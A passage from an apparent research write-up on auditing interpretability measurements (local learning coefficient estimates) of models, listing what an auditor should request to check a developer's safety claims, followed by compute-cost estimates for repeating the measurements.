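| Every run started, its loss trace, and when the developer fixed the settings | Settings chosen afterwards, dropped runs | None |
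| Standard errors, ESS and R-hat, using losses on a fixed sample of data | Noise mistaken for a change | None |
| Full-data loss and gradient at each checkpoint | Estimates lowered by unfinished training | None |
| Repeat with half the step size and twice the steps | False reassurance, false alarms from batch noise | 2 |
| Repeat with a different γ | Ranking that holds at only one resolution | 1 |
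| Number of candidates, and a fresh estimate of any that the developer selected | Selection by luck | Up to 1 |
| Every use of the measurement or its data in training | Loss of independence | None |
| Share of each kind of input in the data, with separate losses | Blindness to rare behavior | None |
| The exact safety claim, with a behavioral test not used in training | Low complexity mistaken for safety | None |

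Much of the first item is already routine. Hitchcock et al. and Wang et al. both publish tables of their sampler settings. The repeats bring the total to about five times the original sampling, plus some extra loss evaluations and whatever the behavioral test requires.

For small models, this takes a manageable but not negligible amount of compute. Each LLC curve for the attention head took Hitchcock and Hoogland about 15 minutes on a TPUv4, a Google AI chip, so a full report on that head would take about 75 minutes. Training the whole model, which has 32 heads, took about an hour.

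Repeating the reward model's measurement in full four more times would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, since the original took about 2,000. Most of that computation probably went into evaluating losses. Wang and colleagues computed the loss on all 74,508 training pairs at each of 400 draws, or about 30 million evaluations, while the sampler's own steps processed only about 192,000 pairs. An auditor could repeat the sampling under other settings and evaluate only the benchmark and a random 1,000 training pairs, which would probably add less than the original 2,000 GPU-hours. The auditor should draw those pairs only after the developer has handed over the original results.
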